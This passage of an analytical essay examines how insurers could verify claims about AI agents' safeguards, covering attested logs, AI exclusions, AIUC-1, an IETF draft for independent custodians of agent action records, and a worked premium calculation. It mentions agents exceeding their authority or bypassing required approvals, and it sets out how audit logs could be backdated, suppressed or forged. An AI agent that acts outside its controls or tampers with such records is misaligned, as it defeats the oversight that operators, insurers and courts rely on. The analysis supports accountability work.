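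Travelers had a reason to check the answer earlier. ICS had disclosed that hackers broke in during December 2020 with an administrator's username and password, the kind of attack MFA is meant to stop. It also said it had since improved its security. Forrester's *Who's Responsible For Cyber Insurance Policy Misrepresentations?* argues that failing to validate such statements is costly for both parties. Travelers learned of the problem only after a loss, when ICS could no longer fix it.

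Insurers call a signed statement like this one an attestation, though it involves no hardware. They still use such statements. In At-Bay's *Cyber Short Insurance Application* (2026), for example, a senior officer declares that the answers are true to the best of their knowledge, after reasonable inquiry, and that the insurer may rely on them.

### Application, policy period and claim

Suppose a firm insures its payments agent and tells the insurer that a filter checks every payment order. The insurer needs evidence for that statement at three different times.

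| Moment | The insurer's question | What an attested record could show | Who should hold a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Is the filter in place? | The filter's measurement on each listed server, with the insurer's nonce | The insurer and the firm |
| Policy period | Is it still in place? | A changed measurement, a changed setting or a missed report | The insurer or an outside custodian |
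| Claim | Did it check this payment? | The log entry, anchored before the dispute | A custodian independent of both |

A hardware signature might not have exposed the alleged misstatement at ICS. If the firewall did use MFA, a genuine attestation report from it would have supported the answer "yes". Travelers would also have needed a list of every machine that administrators could log in to. For the payments agent, the equivalent is a list of every key and password that can move money, which the insurer should get from the bank.

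The insurer may need the report from the application to prove that the firm misdescribed its system, and an honest firm may need it to defend itself against that accusation.

The firm could switch the filter off the day after its cover starts. *OMP Domain Profile* (Adebayo, Apalowo and Makanjuola, 2026) proposes a sealed record of every change to the settings of the software that decides whether a person must review an AI decision. An insurer could then compare the settings at the time of an error with those the firm disclosed when it applied. Regular attestation would add evidence of which software was running, but someone at the insurer has to read the alerts. An insurer that learns that the filter is missing and keeps collecting premiums may weaken its case for refusing a later claim.

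A log that only the firm holds may be gone by the time the firm files a claim, because ransomware can destroy logs. The insurer shouldn't be the only holder either, since it saves money if an entry that supports the claim disappears.

### AI exclusions

Many older liability policies don't mention AI, so they may cover AI losses that the insurer never priced. Fenwick, a law firm, compares this "silent" cover with the early years of cyber insurance, before insurers wrote exclusions and separate cyber policies.

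Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy forms for American insurers, released three exclusions for generative AI with a January 2026 edition date. Form CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for products and completed work. In July a Verisk vice president who helped write the forms didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The insurer Berkley has a broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional errors, which extends to a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

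These forms don't require evidence from the policyholder, but a log could help decide whether an exclusion applies. Verisk defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The chat assistant plainly fits that definition. If a wrong answer instead came from a fixed list of replies that a programmer wrote, an attested record of which program produced it would support the operator's argument that the exclusion doesn't apply. The parties could still dispute whether the injury "arose out of" the model in some other way.

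### What AI insurers ask for

Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes how it examines the way the developer built the model, analyses the model's inputs and outputs, and estimates future errors from past performance. Mosaic, another insurer, offers similar cover with a performance threshold in the policy. The Royal Gazette gives the example of a tool that must catch at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. The parties check this by comparing the tool's predictions with what really happened. If a bank has already confirmed which transactions were fraudulent, a hardware signature adds little to the evidence of those outcomes, but it could help show that nobody changed the predictions afterwards.

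Armilla, which sells AI policies underwritten at Lloyd's of London, offers up to $25 million of cover per customer and $5 million per model. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* describes setting prices from a technical review of each system. Because cover is limited per model, the parties may need to establish which model caused a loss. A hash of the model's weights, computed by measured code, would help.

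Cowbell will sell a policy for AI agents in the United States from 1 January 2027. An "AI Incident" triggers cover, and the term includes an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or failing to stay within established controls. The policy may pay for investigating an incident and preserving evidence, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). However, an investigation paid for after the incident can't recover an entry that the agent's software never wrote.

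AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents from a company that also insures them. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, certification includes technical tests for problems such as unsafe tool calls, followed by an independent audit of the evidence. The standard's control E015, described in myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, requires logging, and a screenshot of the logging settings is typical evidence. Protection against tampering is only "supplemental", and the examples are write-once storage, hashes and append-only databases.

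The security specialist Zeltser compares the arrangement behind AIUC-1 with the one that inflated credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt their own insurance business. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools and model versions an audit covered. Attested measurements would let a buyer check later whether the vendor still runs the same versions.

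Munich Re, Armilla and Cowbell don't list hardware attestation among their published requirements, and neither does E015. Underwriters may ask individual clients for more. Adebayo and colleagues stated in April 2026 that no AI liability product required or received cryptographic evidence about individual decisions. They work for Veridom, whose protocol would supply such evidence, so they have an interest in pointing out the gap.

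Insurers can change their requirements quickly after large losses. More cyber insurers began to demand MFA after the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Using Multi-Factor Authentication as a Prerequisite to Cyber Liability Coverage*.

### An independent custodian

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), an IETF draft, calls for an independent custodian to hold records of AI agents' actions for regulators, courts and insurers to read. The operator signs one record for each "material action", such as a payment, a contract or a credit decision. The custodian adds the record to a chain and returns a receipt with the record's position and time of arrival. Readers can check the chain without seeing the customer's data.

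The custodian must have no financial interest in how the agent behaves. An insurer that pays for the agent's mistakes would therefore not qualify, although it could keep copies of the receipts.

Under the draft, the custodian rejects any record submitted more than 300 seconds after the operator captured it. But the operator's software supplies the capture time, and the draft doesn't limit how long before capture the action may have happened. An operator could submit a record in June, with a June capture time, for a payment supposedly made in March. To notice the delay, the insurer would have to compare the claimed payment date with the arrival time on the receipt.

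Emirdag also argues that a gap in the sequence numbers would reveal a suppressed record even if an attacker controlled the recording software. This is true only if the software numbered the record before the attacker suppressed it.

The operator must keep its signing key in a hardware security module, a device that stores keys and signs on request. Like the TSE in a German till, the module will sign a false record from any program connected to it. The draft doesn't require a TEE or an attestation report to identify that program. Emirdag concedes that an operator and custodian who collude can still invent or suppress records. This version of the draft expired on 15 October 2026.

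### One claim, with invented numbers

In a hypothetical case, an AI payments agent sends $500,000 to a fraudster, and the firm using it claims the money from its insurer. The firm had stated on its insurance application that a filter checked every order. How much would it have been worth to the insurer to test that statement?

Suppose 1,000 firms apply and all give the same answer. The answer is true for 900 of them, and each of these has a 2% chance of such a claim in a year. The other 100 have no working filter, and each has a 10% chance. Leaving out expenses and profit, the insurer charges every firm $10,000, the average yearly cost of claims from a firm with a filter. Claims from a firm without one average $50,000 a year, so the insurer loses an average of $40,000 a year on each undetected misstatement.

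Ordinary checks expose 20 of the 100 misstatements, and attested records expose 70. The insurer turns away the firms it catches. Its gain per applicant, in dollars, is the share of false answers, times the improvement in detection, times the extra risk, times the size of the loss:

$$0.10 \times (0.70 - 0.20) \times (0.10 - 0.02) \times 500{,}000 = 2{,}000$$

At the hourly prices in the guardrail experiment by Jin and colleagues, a server with an enclave costs about $1,590 a year more than an ordinary one. If each firm needs one such server, the gain exceeds the cost by about $410. If it needs a second server, or a few days of an engineer's time, attested logging costs more than it saves. The firm pays for the server but the insurer receives the gain, so the insurer would have to offer a discount.

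The gain is smaller if the insurer would discover some misstatements anyway, as Travelers did. If the insurer finds half of the remaining false answers when it investigates losses, and refuses those claims, the gain falls to about $750 per applicant, well below the cost of the server. But with losses of $5 million, Armilla's limit per model, the gain is ten times as large in either case. On these figures, insurers should ask for attested logs on their largest policies first.

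Honest firms would benefit too, because the insurer would have less reason to contest their claims. With ordinary checks, the insurer expects 18 claims a year from firms that have a filter and 8 from firms that falsely said they had one, which is about 31% of the total. With attested records, it expects 18 and 3, and the share from firms that gave a false answer falls to 14%.

### Many losses at once

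These calculations assume that each firm's losses are independent, which would be less accurate if every firm had to run the same protected software. Suppose the insurer approves only one filter, and an attacker gets past it at 5% of the 900 firms before anyone can fix it. The insurer would face 45 extra claims totaling $22.5 million, after collecting $9 million in premiums from all 900 firms.

A hardware flaw that leaks keys simultaneously weakens the evidence from every firm with the same kind of chip. The flaw doesn't by itself send money to the wrong account, but if the chip also protects the key that authorises payments, a thief who extracts the keys can cause that loss as well as falsify the record.

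Such linked losses are a concern beyond hardware. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that the US government cover catastrophic AI losses that private insurers can't absorb, on the model of the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear accidents. It also recommends that governments license independent organisations to verify AI risk assessments.

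To limit its exposure, an insurer could use attestation reports to count how many clients depend on the same filter or chip, and then cap the total cover it sells to that group.

### Records that count against the insured

A firm may prefer not to have a record that its insurer can use to refuse payment. Under the proposal by Adebayo and colleagues, an insurer may treat a gap in the log as a breach of the policy, and settings that differ from those on the application may affect cover. A customer who sues may also demand the log, and a court could admit it as evidence against the firm. The firm could respond by recording fewer events or deleting records as soon as the law allows.

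Policies like Cowbell's partly reverse this incentive. If cover begins when an agent fails to stay within its controls, the firm needs a record of that failure to support its claim. It may be tempted to fake one, for example by presenting an employee's theft as the agent's error. An attested gateway could help the insurer detect this, because it would record whether the payment order came through the agent's connection or another one.

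Discounts can also tempt firms to fake human review. Adebayo and colleagues recommend charging less for decisions that a named person reviewed than for those the AI made alone. A firm could save money by having an employee click "approve" on every recommendation without reading it. The log would correctly record the employee's name and the time of each click. The times might reveal the practice if, for example, one person approved 400 loans in ten minutes.

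An insurer could make it less risky for the firm to keep honest records by promising not to void a policy over a filter failure that the firm reports within a day. The insurer would then learn of the failure while the firm could still switch the agent off.
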